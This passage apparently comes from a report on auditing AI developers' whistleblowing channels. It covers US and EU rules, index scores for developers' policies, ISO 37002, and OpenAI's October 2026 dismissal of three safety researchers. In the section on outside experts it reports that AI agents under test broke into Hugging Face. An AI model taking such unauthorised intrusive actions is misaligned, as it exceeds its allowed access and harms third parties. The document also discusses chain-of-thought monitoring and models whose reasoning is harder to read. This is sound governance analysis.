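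Large developers in Illinois must also run an internal channel that staff who deal with critical safety risks can use anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. California's SB 53 has similar duties. But the Illinois channel requirement is in section 20 of the Act, and the audit covers compliance with section 10, on the developer's safety framework. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit's scope in the same way. An Illinois auditor could therefore find full compliance without reading any staff reports. The Act's list of violations that carry a civil penalty also omits failure to run the channel.

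A developer can close this gap itself by including a commitment like the one on triage above in its framework. Section 10 requires the developer to comply with its framework, which must describe its internal governance practices, its approach to international standards and how it reviews risk assessments before deployment. The annual audit would then cover the commitment, and breaking it could cost up to $1 million for a first violation. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to leave such commitments out. The auditor must separately assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, and could examine how objections reach those staff.

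The federal government might still intervene. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a FRONTIER Act that would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing. Trahan's outline of 19 November 2026 would instead keep more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

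California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. The secretary of state chaptered it on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that are implemented for an AI system or model and are necessary to comply with state law. An audit of the internal channel that SB 53 requires might qualify, although a company could argue that the channel serves its staff and isn't "implemented for" a model.

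Several of AB 1405's rules would improve this kind of audit anyway. Registered auditors must name the standards they apply and report any material gaps in their evidence or access. They can't audit a process they materially designed, so a firm that wrote the developer's reporting procedure couldn't audit it. The bill's whistleblower provisions protect the auditor's employees but add no protection for the developer's. A companion law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations, according to an announcement by Sen. Jerry McNerney.

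In Europe, the reason to commission an audit comes from Measure 8.3, on "healthy risk culture", in the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025). According to ASIS International's summary, signs of such a culture include staff using internal reporting channels and their reports getting an appropriate response. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also mentions regularly informing staff about whistleblower protection and allowing them to challenge decisions. Challenging decisions is closer to a technical safety disagreement than anything in ISO's definition of wrongdoing.

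These are examples, so an auditor would have to turn them into testable criteria, as with ISO's recommendations. Signing the code is also optional, and developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. But the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory that had tested its reporting channel would then have better evidence to offer than one with only a policy.

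In September 2026, six of the companies also signed a White House accord, which CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* describes as voluntary and nonbinding. Its terms include independent external audits and a board committee to oversee internal and external reports. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An evaluator who works alongside the safety staff may hear objections that never enter a formal channel. To test the channel itself, the evaluator would need access to case files and release records, which the developer would have to grant in writing before the first dispute.

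## Reading AI developers' published policies against good practice

Before interviewing anyone, an auditor usually reads the developer's reporting policy, code of conduct and safety framework, and lists what the company has promised, to whom and how firmly. A company that writes "we aim to" rather than "we will" can fail to act without breaking a commitment. For the researcher who objects to a safety test, the auditor mainly checks whether the policy covers her kind of concern, who receives it and what that person has to do next.

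Two nonprofits have published part of this analysis. The Future of Life Institute scores developers' whistleblowing policies for its AI Safety Index, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports AI staff who want to flag risks, reviews individual policies. Their findings are a good starting point, but some of the scores don't match the text of the policies, so the auditor has to check the findings against it.

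### Scores for seven developers and for ISO 37002

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored seven developers out of ten on each of 29 items, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company acknowledges a report within seven days. The institute also scored ISO 37002, in a column headed "gold standard", but marked the four items about AI safety as not applicable. It scored the developers again in two later editions but left out ISO 37002.

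| | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 37002 | 8.35 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.5 |

The gap between ISO 37002 and the developers in July 2025 is wide, but the overall figures aren't strictly comparable because each is a plain average of section averages, with four sections for ISO 37002 and five for the developers. Without the AI section, OpenAI would have scored 3.4 and Meta 3.1, while xAI would have dropped to 1.4, because more than half of its total came from AI-specific protections. Averaging by section also gives more weight to items in shorter sections, so protection for people who report breaches of a safety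 framework, one of four AI items, counts twice as much as anonymous two-way reporting, one of eight items on channels.

The July table also has a misprint in the row on anti-retaliation provisions, where a repeated figure shifts the scores from OpenAI onwards one column to the right. As printed, the row gives ISO 37002 a 0, wrongly implying that the standard offers nothing against retaliation, and gives Zhipu AI, which has no points anywhere else, a 4. The section averages are correct only if ISO 37002 scored 9, OpenAI 5, xAI 4 and Zhipu AI 0.

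ISO 37002 scored lowest on protection for people who go to the media (3 points), regular third-party certification (3) and the right to appeal the outcome of an investigation (4). A developer that copied the standard into its policy would still be weak in these areas. The low certification score is unsurprising for a guidance standard. The low appeals score matters more to the researcher, because if the case team closes her objection, an appeal is the obvious way to have someone else review it before the release.

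None of the 29 items covers whether a concern reaches the people who decide on a release. The closest items are an impartial recipient, ideally attached to the board, and protection for staff who report pressure to deploy a model despite worrying levels of risk. A developer could score 10 on every item even if its executives didn't know about an objection to the model they were about to release.

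### How the scores changed

Google DeepMind's score more than tripled between July and November 2025, and Anthropic's nearly doubled. Anthropic still had no public policy in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The institute relied on the company's transparency page and survey answers. A developer can therefore raise its score by telling the institute more, without changing anything for its staff.

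Some scores fell just as sharply. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 7 points in July for measuring how well its system works and 8 for independent certification, but 0 for both in November. xAI's score for AI-specific provisions fell from 6 to 0. The November table shows a broader weakness in system governance, the section on metrics, record-keeping, training and certification, where Meta scored 1 and every other developer scored 0. No developer got any points for appeals.

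The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute names ISO 37002, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive as the three sources for its items. System governance is still the weakest section. Meta scored 2, all for training, and the other eight developers scored 0. Google DeepMind was the only developer to score any points for appeals, with 5.

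The order of the top three in 2026 doesn't mean much. The institute gave Google DeepMind 10 on each of the four AI items but printed the average as 9. Correcting that would raise Google DeepMind's overall score to 5.8, ahead of Anthropic's. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, down from 10 in November, although under its policy staff can report anonymously and the company can reply without learning who they are. Full marks on that item would raise its overall score from 5.4 to 5.6.

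In the index's letter grades for governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. A panel of experts sets these grades without fixed weights and also considers company structure and how each developer has treated people who spoke up, so an auditor shouldn't read a grade as a rating of the policy itself.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI was the first of these developers to publish its policy, in October 2024. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed AI safety as a reportable matter, but covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. That entry would not have covered the over-read result, where everyone follows the rules but some staff think management draws too much from a test.

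The research dispute does fit the current version. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which includes any good-faith concern that the company's products, models or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, gaps in launch processes and insufficient mitigations for known risks. Staff in the dispute would have to connect the research to a model or product, but the examples also include "emerging risk from new model capabilities".

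The test for good faith also suits technical disagreements. The researcher must reasonably believe that her concern "needs to be further addressed", but she doesn't have to believe that anyone did anything wrong. OpenAI promises to protect her from retaliation, which it defines as adverse action taken because someone used their rights under the policy or to discourage people from raising concerns. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so if she got a poor rating after objecting, she and her manager might well disagree about whether the rating was retaliation.

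OpenAI expects staff to raise most safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions. If that feels uncomfortable or an issue needs more attention, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that Compliance manages. Compliance then reviews the concern with subject matter experts. The stated goal is to check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information, and to inform or escalate further if necessary.

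This goal comes closer than any of the institute's 29 items to addressing whether an objection reaches the people who decide. But Compliance has a lot of discretion in pursuing it. It may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that already involves the right people. In that case, OpenAI hasn't promised to pass the objection on to them. The executives could have seen the test report and still not know that a member of the test team thinks they have misread it.

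OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, but both limits appear in the part of its policy on misconduct. Someone who raises an AI safety concern will hear from Compliance when the review ends, and the policy sets no date for that. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave OpenAI full marks for both acknowledgement and feedback.

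An intentional violation of OpenAI's AI safety policies counts as misconduct, so if staff believe somebody skipped the test deliberately, an investigation team takes the case and the time limits apply. If they believe it was an oversight, the case goes to expert review without time limits. A researcher in a hurry therefore has a reason to accuse a colleague of acting on purpose, even though having a separate category for safety concerns should make such accusations unnecessary.

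### AIWI's assessment

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compares the new policy with 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the 2024 version. AIWI found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical: a stronger Compliance team, the separate category for AI safety, and the time limits. Like the institute, AIWI didn't mention that the time limits are in the misconduct part of the policy.

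The count of eight is generous because it includes partial fixes, and AIWI describes its review as preliminary. The count also doesn't show how much AIWI influenced the changes, since OpenAI said it had begun revising the policy before receiving the recommendations.

AIWI found several remaining gaps in the text of the policy, though it noted that OpenAI may have practices it hasn't written down:

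- **Appeals.** The policy doesn't mention an appeal, or a direct route to the board's safety committee, for staff who disagree with an outcome.
- **Independence.** It is unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and the executives.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI doesn't set out how it measures the system's performance or whether it regularly reports on it to the board, staff or public.
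- **Confidentiality.** OpenAI promises to get consent before sharing a person's identity only in the appendix for the European Union.

AIWI also noted that OpenAI's policy omits some of the duties in California's SB 53, including a separate process for cases involving senior leaders. The Future of Life Institute gave the same policy 10 out of 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives. The difference may be because the institute also used OpenAI's survey answers, in which the company said that staff can report to a board member or board committee. An auditor should ask OpenAI where staff can find that route.

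AIWI names Transparency International's best practice principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU directive as the standards for its analysis of the 2024 policy. The analysis is not an assessment against ISO 37002, although one of the experts who contributed to and reviewed it, Vandekerckhove, led the drafting of that standard. AIWI also used the Future of Life Institute's data to compare OpenAI's policy with the company's reported practices, and the institute credits AIWI with supporting its own research on policy quality. An auditor therefore shouldn't count agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

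AIWI advises staff to see a lawyer before they raise a high-stakes concern internally. It cites research in which people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure can make internal reporting look riskier than it is, because most people report internally first. AIWI puts the share who did so at 75% among successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. Still, staff who have read the advice may avoid the internal channel, so an auditor shouldn't assume that few reports mean few concerns.

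### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Unpublished internal policies cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside system. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at the time Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they are about that officer. An officer who works with the framework can probably understand a technical objection quickly, but an auditor would also want to know what part the officer played in the disputed decision.

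This policy covers the skipped test if the framework required that test. It covers the case where management read too much into a result only if the researcher can point to a requirement that this reading breaches. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it updated the reporting policy in February 2026 and added a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations. That would suit a researcher who isn't sure whether her objection counts as a violation.

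In the same survey, Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy explicitly covers credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. This is broader than the scope of the published document, and it also seems broader than Anthropic's description of its internal whistleblowing policy as covering potential violations of law, company policies and the company's standards. An auditor would have to read the internal policy to find out whether it covers a concern about the over-read result.

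The auditor also needs the versions of the reporting policy and the framework that were in force when the researcher objected, because a reporting policy that covers noncompliance with the framework changes in scope whenever the framework changes. The February update matched version 3.0 of the framework, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. The index can't replace these documents, because the institute dates Anthropic's reporting policy to February 2026 in one place and to 24 March in another.

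Anthropic also committed to verifying compliance with its reporting policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called it the first frontier AI company to make such a commitment publicly. In 2026, the institute gave Anthropic 0 points for effectiveness metrics and 0 for independent certification. These judgements can both hold because Anthropic promised to check its system but gave no details of what it would measure, while the institute's item on metrics lists specific measures, such as appeal rates and retaliation incidents.

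### Policies outsiders can't read

As of 3 June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers in the index with a public whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on internal policies. Meta summarizes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy in its code of conduct but hasn't published the policy itself. Mistral says it has a formal policy, and Alibaba's code of ethics refers to whistleblower rules. The Future of Life Institute found no public policy for DeepSeek or Z.ai.

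xAI has a policy too, and gave its reason for keeping it private in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The policy "only applies to xAI employees", a reason that almost any company could give. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, responded when Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article from December 2025, asked about their willingness to publish. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. He declined to name the company.

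Meta told the institute that it was developing a protocol for reports about noncompliance with its safety framework and about specific and substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risks. All such reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. On paper this is the most direct of the three routes, because Meta commits to passing on every report, while OpenAI's policy leaves that decision to Compliance. But the protocol was unfinished when Meta described it, and the over-read result would qualify only if the possible harm was serious enough.

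An auditor working for the company can ask for unpublished policies and should report any refusal as a limit on the audit. Outside readers have only the survey answers, which can be hard to reconcile with the documents. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said in the November 2025 survey that its policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies. But it linked to the 2024 version, whose AI safety entry covered only violations. An auditor would ask OpenAI which passage it meant.

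### What document review misses

The Future of Life Institute gives 0 points wherever it has no information. If a developer's case team answers every safety concern within a day, but the developer has neither published this practice nor mentioned it in the survey, it scores the same as a developer that ignores its staff. A developer that publishes a seven-day promise gets 10 points, even if it has never kept it. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

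Meta shows how far a company's conduct can be from its policy. The institute calls Meta's policy scores reasonable but says the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines them. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about Meta, faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Although her case had nothing to do with a safety test, a researcher deciding whether to object to one may give it more weight than anything in the policy.

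Published case statistics would help close the gap. AIWI wants companies to report how many concerns they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation occurs and how satisfied whistleblowers are. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics, according to the institute. AIWI notes that Anthropic has informally shared some information about how staff use its channel, in a review with the AI evaluation organization METR.

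Document review is more reliable for establishing what a company hasn't promised. An auditor can report from OpenAI's policy alone that it sets no deadline for reviewing an AI safety concern. The policy doesn't show whether Compliance takes two days or two months, so the auditor has to ask for the date each concern arrived, the date its review ended and the release date of the model it was about.

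## Checking trust, impartiality and protection

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company says Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni mishandled sensitive information. The three researchers dispute this and say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. In January, OpenAI had promised in its reporting policy to protect staff from retaliation, but an auditor who reread the policy on 2 October could not have learned from it who was right or what staff now believed.

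Documents alone are not enough to check ISO 37002's three principles of trust, impartiality and protection. An auditor also needs to know what staff expect to happen if they object, who judged earlier objections, and what happened to the people who raised them.

### Trust

The introduction to ISO 37002 links trust to committed leaders, early reporting, less harm to whistleblowers and an open culture. The guidance on trust is in clauses 5.1 (leadership), 7.3 (awareness) and 7.4 (communication). WeMoral quotes a sentence saying that trust depends on whether staff believe that management supports the system. If so, an auditor checking trust is trying to measure what staff believe.

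A policy and training records show what management agreed to and who completed a course, but not whether staff trust the protection they are promised. A researcher who doubts a safety test may correctly answer in a training quiz that her company forbids retaliation, yet still expect to lose a promotion if she objects. She may have learned to expect this from what happened to a colleague, which her training record would not show.

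Clause 7.3.3 covers training for leaders and other specific roles. The researcher's manager will probably be the first to hear her objection, so an auditor could check the training by giving twenty managers the same invented objection to a safety test and asking each what they would do with it that day. If all twenty have completed the course but twelve would wait for the next team meeting, the training hasn't worked.

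Statements from leaders are also weak evidence because they are so easy to make. OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with the dismissed researchers' recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the AI commentator thezvi pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. He argued that staff will believe only signals that require a sacrifice or are otherwise credible, and that speaking up must not harm a person's career.

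An auditor can look for such signals by asking the developer to list every time in the past two years that a staff objection delayed a release or changed a test. If there are none, either the objections were all weak or management was unwilling to delay or change anything in response, and the case files should help the auditor tell which. The auditor can also compare the later ratings, duties and promotions of people who objected with those of colleagues at the same level. One poor rating proves little, but it would be worrying if most objectors fell behind.

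Surveys measure belief more directly, but frightened staff are probably the least likely to answer. Suppose a developer surveys 200 people, 120 reply, and 96 of those say they would raise a serious safety concern. The company can report 80%, but the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, because the views of the other 80 are unknown. Results for a team of eight also need careful handling, because a manager may be able to guess who wrote what.

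ISO wants people to come forward early, so the auditor can also use records of earlier concerns to measure how long people waited to raise them after first having the evidence, counting from the date of a test report, for example. If researchers used to object within a week and now wait two months, they may have lost confidence in the channel. A rise in anonymous reports is harder to interpret, since it could mean that staff are afraid or that the anonymous channel has improved.

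Staff also judge the system by the feedback they get. If the company explains its decision only to the researcher, her colleagues will know that she objected and that the release went ahead, and they may conclude that nobody listened. A short internal account of what the reviewers found would help, although removing her name may not hide her identity in a small field. The auditor should compare such accounts with the case files, since a company could share only the cases that make it look good.

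Communication also has to cover what staff may say to outsiders. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. Anthropic has published a rule of this kind. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic is giving staff from METR, the AI evaluation organization, "employee-like access" and tells its own employees to share information with them except in categories such as model architectures. Employees can apply that rule before speaking, though some cases will be borderline, such as whether "the new model writes down less of its reasoning" is a statement about architecture.

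A lack of trust also weakens the auditor's evidence. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worried that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If she is right, reassuring interviews could mean either that all is well or that staff are afraid to complain. The auditor should therefore choose the interviewees without the company's help, speak to some of them off the premises, and include people who have left. ISO's definition of a whistleblower covers former staff, so the company can't object that they are outside the system.

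### Impartiality

Clause 5.3.2 covers the whistleblowing management function, and clause 5.3.3 covers delegated decisions about a case, which people without a conflict of interest should make. ISO defines an investigation as "independent" and competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. If the concern is a technical objection, an AI developer may be unable to find anyone who is both independent and competent to investigate it.

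Suppose nine people at the company can interpret the test that the researcher disputes. Five designed or ran it, and two used the result to advise the executives that the release was safe. The eighth is the researcher herself, and the ninth works on another project but reports to the same director as the test's designers. The company's lawyers and compliance officers had no part in the test, but they can't tell whether the model did well because it is safe or because the questions resembled its training data. If staff own shares, the lawyers may also gain from a successful release, so everyone inside the company has some stake in the outcome.

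Impartiality usually fails when someone judges a complaint about their own work, which is easy to miss in a case file. For example, a compliance officer receives a researcher's objection to a test and sends it to a subject matter expert who is also the test's lead designer. He writes two confident pages explaining why the researcher is wrong. The officer has followed the procedure at every step and can't fault his explanation, so she closes the case and records that an expert reviewed it.

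To find conflicts of interest, the auditor compares the reviewer's name with the list of people who worked on the test and with the documents recommending the release. Someone who told the executives that the test was sound has a reputation to protect, even if they didn't work on it. The auditor also checks whom the reviewer reports to, and can ask how often experts have stepped aside because of a conflict. If nine people at a company understand a test and seven of them have a stake in it, a year without any withdrawals suggests that nobody is checking for conflicts.

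A company can reduce the problem by splitting the objection into parts. The researcher says the testers had too little time and the model did well only on familiar questions. A compliance officer can check how long the testers had and whether the report left out any runs. Only comparing the test with the training data, and deciding what the result means for the release, needs an expert. The company still has to hear from the test's designers, because they know things nobody else does, but they should answer questions about the test and leave the judgement to others. For the part that needs an expert, the company has three main options.

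#### A mixed panel

The company could appoint a panel of three people: an expert from another team, an expert who knows the disputed test, and a chair from outside the research organization. This is quick, and the members already have access to confidential material. But the chair may defer to whichever expert sounds more certain, and if that is the one who knows the test best, the panel will reach the same result as the test's designer working alone.

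The company can guard against this by having each panel member write down a view before the panel meets. The auditor can then see whether anyone changed their mind and why. It also helps to interview the chair. If she can't explain in her own words what the researcher objected to, she probably didn't judge the objection.

#### An outside expert

An outsider has no stake in the test but depends on the company for access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the scope of METR's work caused friction. OpenAI says one of its vice presidents wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, and Korbak says he raised concerns that METR would get too little access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry.

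Later arrangements also limit what outsiders can examine. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. If the researcher's objection concerned a model outside that agreement, the expert would have to negotiate access as the release date approached. Anthropic's exception for model architectures could similarly keep an outsider from seeing a new architecture that is in dispute.

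Outside experts can also have views on what they are asked to review. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had publicly called for an investigation of the Hugging Face incident before METR contracted him to help read the logs. He had also drafted a proposal that companies avoid models whose reasoning is harder to read. A company should ask outside experts to declare such positions, as it would ask its own staff. Greenblatt's positions don't make his analysis wrong, and anyone who knows the field well enough to help will probably have opinions about it.

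#### An adviser to the board

If the board's safety committee hires a technical adviser who reports to it, executives can't rewrite the adviser's conclusions or end the contract. But the adviser relies on management for information and may not know the test, and the committee might not meet until after the release. Board members may also already be involved. Balesni says he discussed a proposal on readable reasoning with one board member, who would be a witness in any dispute about that proposal.

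For most objections, a mixed panel that includes an outside expert is probably the best choice, if the company settled the expert's access before the dispute began. The board's adviser is better suited to the narrower questions of whether anyone on the panel has a conflict of interest and whether the company has a good reason to withhold material from the expert. No trials compare these arrangements, so this ranking is based on how each can fail.

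### Protection

Clause 3.13 defines detrimental conduct as an act or omission that is related to whistleblowing and can harm a whistleblower or another relevant interested party. The definition includes threatened, proposed and indirect conduct. Note 1 lists many kinds of harm, including dismissal, poor ratings, isolation, damage to reputation and disclosure of the whistleblower's identity.

Harm to a researcher who raises a concern may be hard to see in an AI developer's personnel records. After objecting to a test, she could lose access to the next model, or stop receiving invitations to release reviews or drafts from colleagues, while her title and salary stay the same. The auditor should compare her access logs, meeting invitations and project assignments from the six months before her objection with those from the six months after, and ask her whether the changes were welcome.

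Besides retaliation, detrimental conduct includes failing to prevent or minimize harm through a reasonable standard of care at any step of the process (note 3). Suppose a handler forwards the researcher's objection to the test team without her name but with a chart that only she could have made. The team works out who wrote it and stops including her. Nobody set out to hurt her, but the handler could have asked for a plainer version or warned her that the chart would identify her.

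Clause 8.3.2 covers assessing and preventing the risk of detrimental conduct. ISO puts it under the assessment of reports, before any investigation, so the auditor should find a note dated from the first days of the case. The note should record who is likely to guess the researcher's identity, who has power over her work, and what the company did about it. If the company wrote the note after she complained of being left out, it had already failed to prevent detrimental conduct, and the note is evidence about clause 8.4.3, which covers addressing such conduct.

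Clause 8.4.2 covers protection and support for the whistleblower. An auditor can check whether somebody outside her reporting line contacted her again after three, six and twelve months, and whether that person had the authority to change anything. Repeated contact is useful because a poor rating or a lost assignment may come long after the case has closed.

Clause 8.4.4 covers protection for the subjects of a report. When the researcher disputes a test, the subjects are in effect its designers. Besides a fair hearing, they need some assurance that an upheld objection won't count against them as misconduct would, because designers who expect punishment have a reason to hide the next flaw. An auditor who interviews only the researcher would not learn whether the designers were protected.

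Clause 8.4.5 extends protection to other relevant interested parties. Note 5 includes people who supported the whistleblower, such as a colleague who reran her analysis, and "prospective or perceived whistleblowers", which would cover someone the test team wrongly suspects of having objected. A legal entity can also be a relevant party, so an outside evaluation firm that took part in a case might have a claim to protection if it then lost its contract.

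Note 4 to the definition of detrimental conduct excludes action to deal with a whistleblower's "own wrongdoing, performance or management" if it is unrelated to their role in whistleblowing. Without this exclusion, an employee could avoid any discipline by filing a report first. But an employer that wants to punish someone for speaking up can nearly always find a rule they have broken. Before applying the exclusion, an auditor therefore needs to find both that the company was dealing with the person's own conduct and that its decision had nothing to do with their report.

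### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

All three researchers had argued within OpenAI for more safety work across the industry. Before joining the company, Balesni and Korbak were lead authors of a paper on the value of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. At OpenAI, Balesni worked on an agreement between companies not to build models that hide this reasoning. Korbak was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and signed a public call to slow AI development.

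On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that a new technique in OpenAI's latest model, Astra, made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak. Its security team interviewed several people, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team saw that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

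In their letter of 8 October, Korbak and colleagues deny leaking the story and say it undermined their work on limits for such models. They believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond their job mandates. They write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say nobody at the company raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

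OpenAI replied the next day in a statement from its research leaders, which Financial Express printed in full. They say a "thorough investigation" found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. They write that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They add that the company is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, that it generally keeps employment matters private, and that a public back-and-forth wouldn't be productive.

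OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and didn't link the dismissals to communication with METR. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, so the reasons they report come from what OpenAI told them in person.

| | Reason the researcher reports | What OpenAI has said about it | Records an auditor would want |
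|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | It hadn't approved Signal, but the use of Signal wasn't the sole reason | His instructions as METR's contact, the list of approved channels, any earlier warning |
| Balesni | Too much contact with outside safety groups, and disappearing messages | The same answer about Signal | The permission he says he had to speak to Greenblatt, and the proposal as he sent it |
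| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | It had no problem with the access itself | Mail logs, her requests to IT, her message to the executive |

Wang says she had the access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it nearly a year earlier, and in September 2026 opened a sensitive email by mistake, which she reported within minutes. Mail logs could settle much of this. If they show that she opened one such email and reported it promptly, an auditor would ask why OpenAI didn't treat it as a good-faith mistake. If they show that she opened many messages over several months, her account leaves out something important.

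The disappearing messages are a harder problem. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and it protects messages on a lost or stolen phone. But it also removes evidence that could have shown whether he and Balesni shared anything confidential, so neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to prove their case. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

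Later events have put more pressure on OpenAI but added little evidence about the dismissals. On 31 October, Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has a culture that puts growth above safety and that it broke its own testing policies. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

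These allegations concern how OpenAI tests its models. Even if a court upheld them all, an auditor still wouldn't know why the company dismissed three people. That information is in OpenAI's files, which supports the point in Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

### What an auditor would need to apply note 4

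The auditor would first have to decide whether the three were whistleblowers in ISO's sense. They say they raised concerns inside OpenAI about designs that would make models harder to understand or control. On the broad reading of "wrongdoing", such designs could qualify as a future risk to public safety, and ISO accepts verbal reports. OpenAI might answer that these discussions were ordinary research debate, which it says happens every day. But the three might be protected even if OpenAI is right about that. If the company suspected them of giving safety information to a journalist, they could count as perceived whistleblowers even though they deny doing so.

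The auditor needs a record of who recommended the dismissals, who approved them and what those people had read, because the person who delivers a decision may not have made it. The security team ran the interviews, and Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. It would also matter if anyone involved in the decision had argued with the researchers over METR's access or the proposed limits on model designs. Such disagreements are normal, and protecting intellectual property is a legitimate aim, but someone who argued against a researcher shouldn't decide alone whether that researcher keeps their job.

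For each researcher, OpenAI should be able to identify the sentence in a policy that was broken, the version in force at the time, and the act that broke it. The three dismissals happened at the same hour, which suggests a joint decision, but the researchers report quite different reasons. A document that OpenAI wrote before the meetings would be much better evidence than an explanation prepared after the dispute became public. The auditor should also check whether that document includes the alleged breach of trust "beyond" the letter, and whether the researchers had a chance to answer that allegation.

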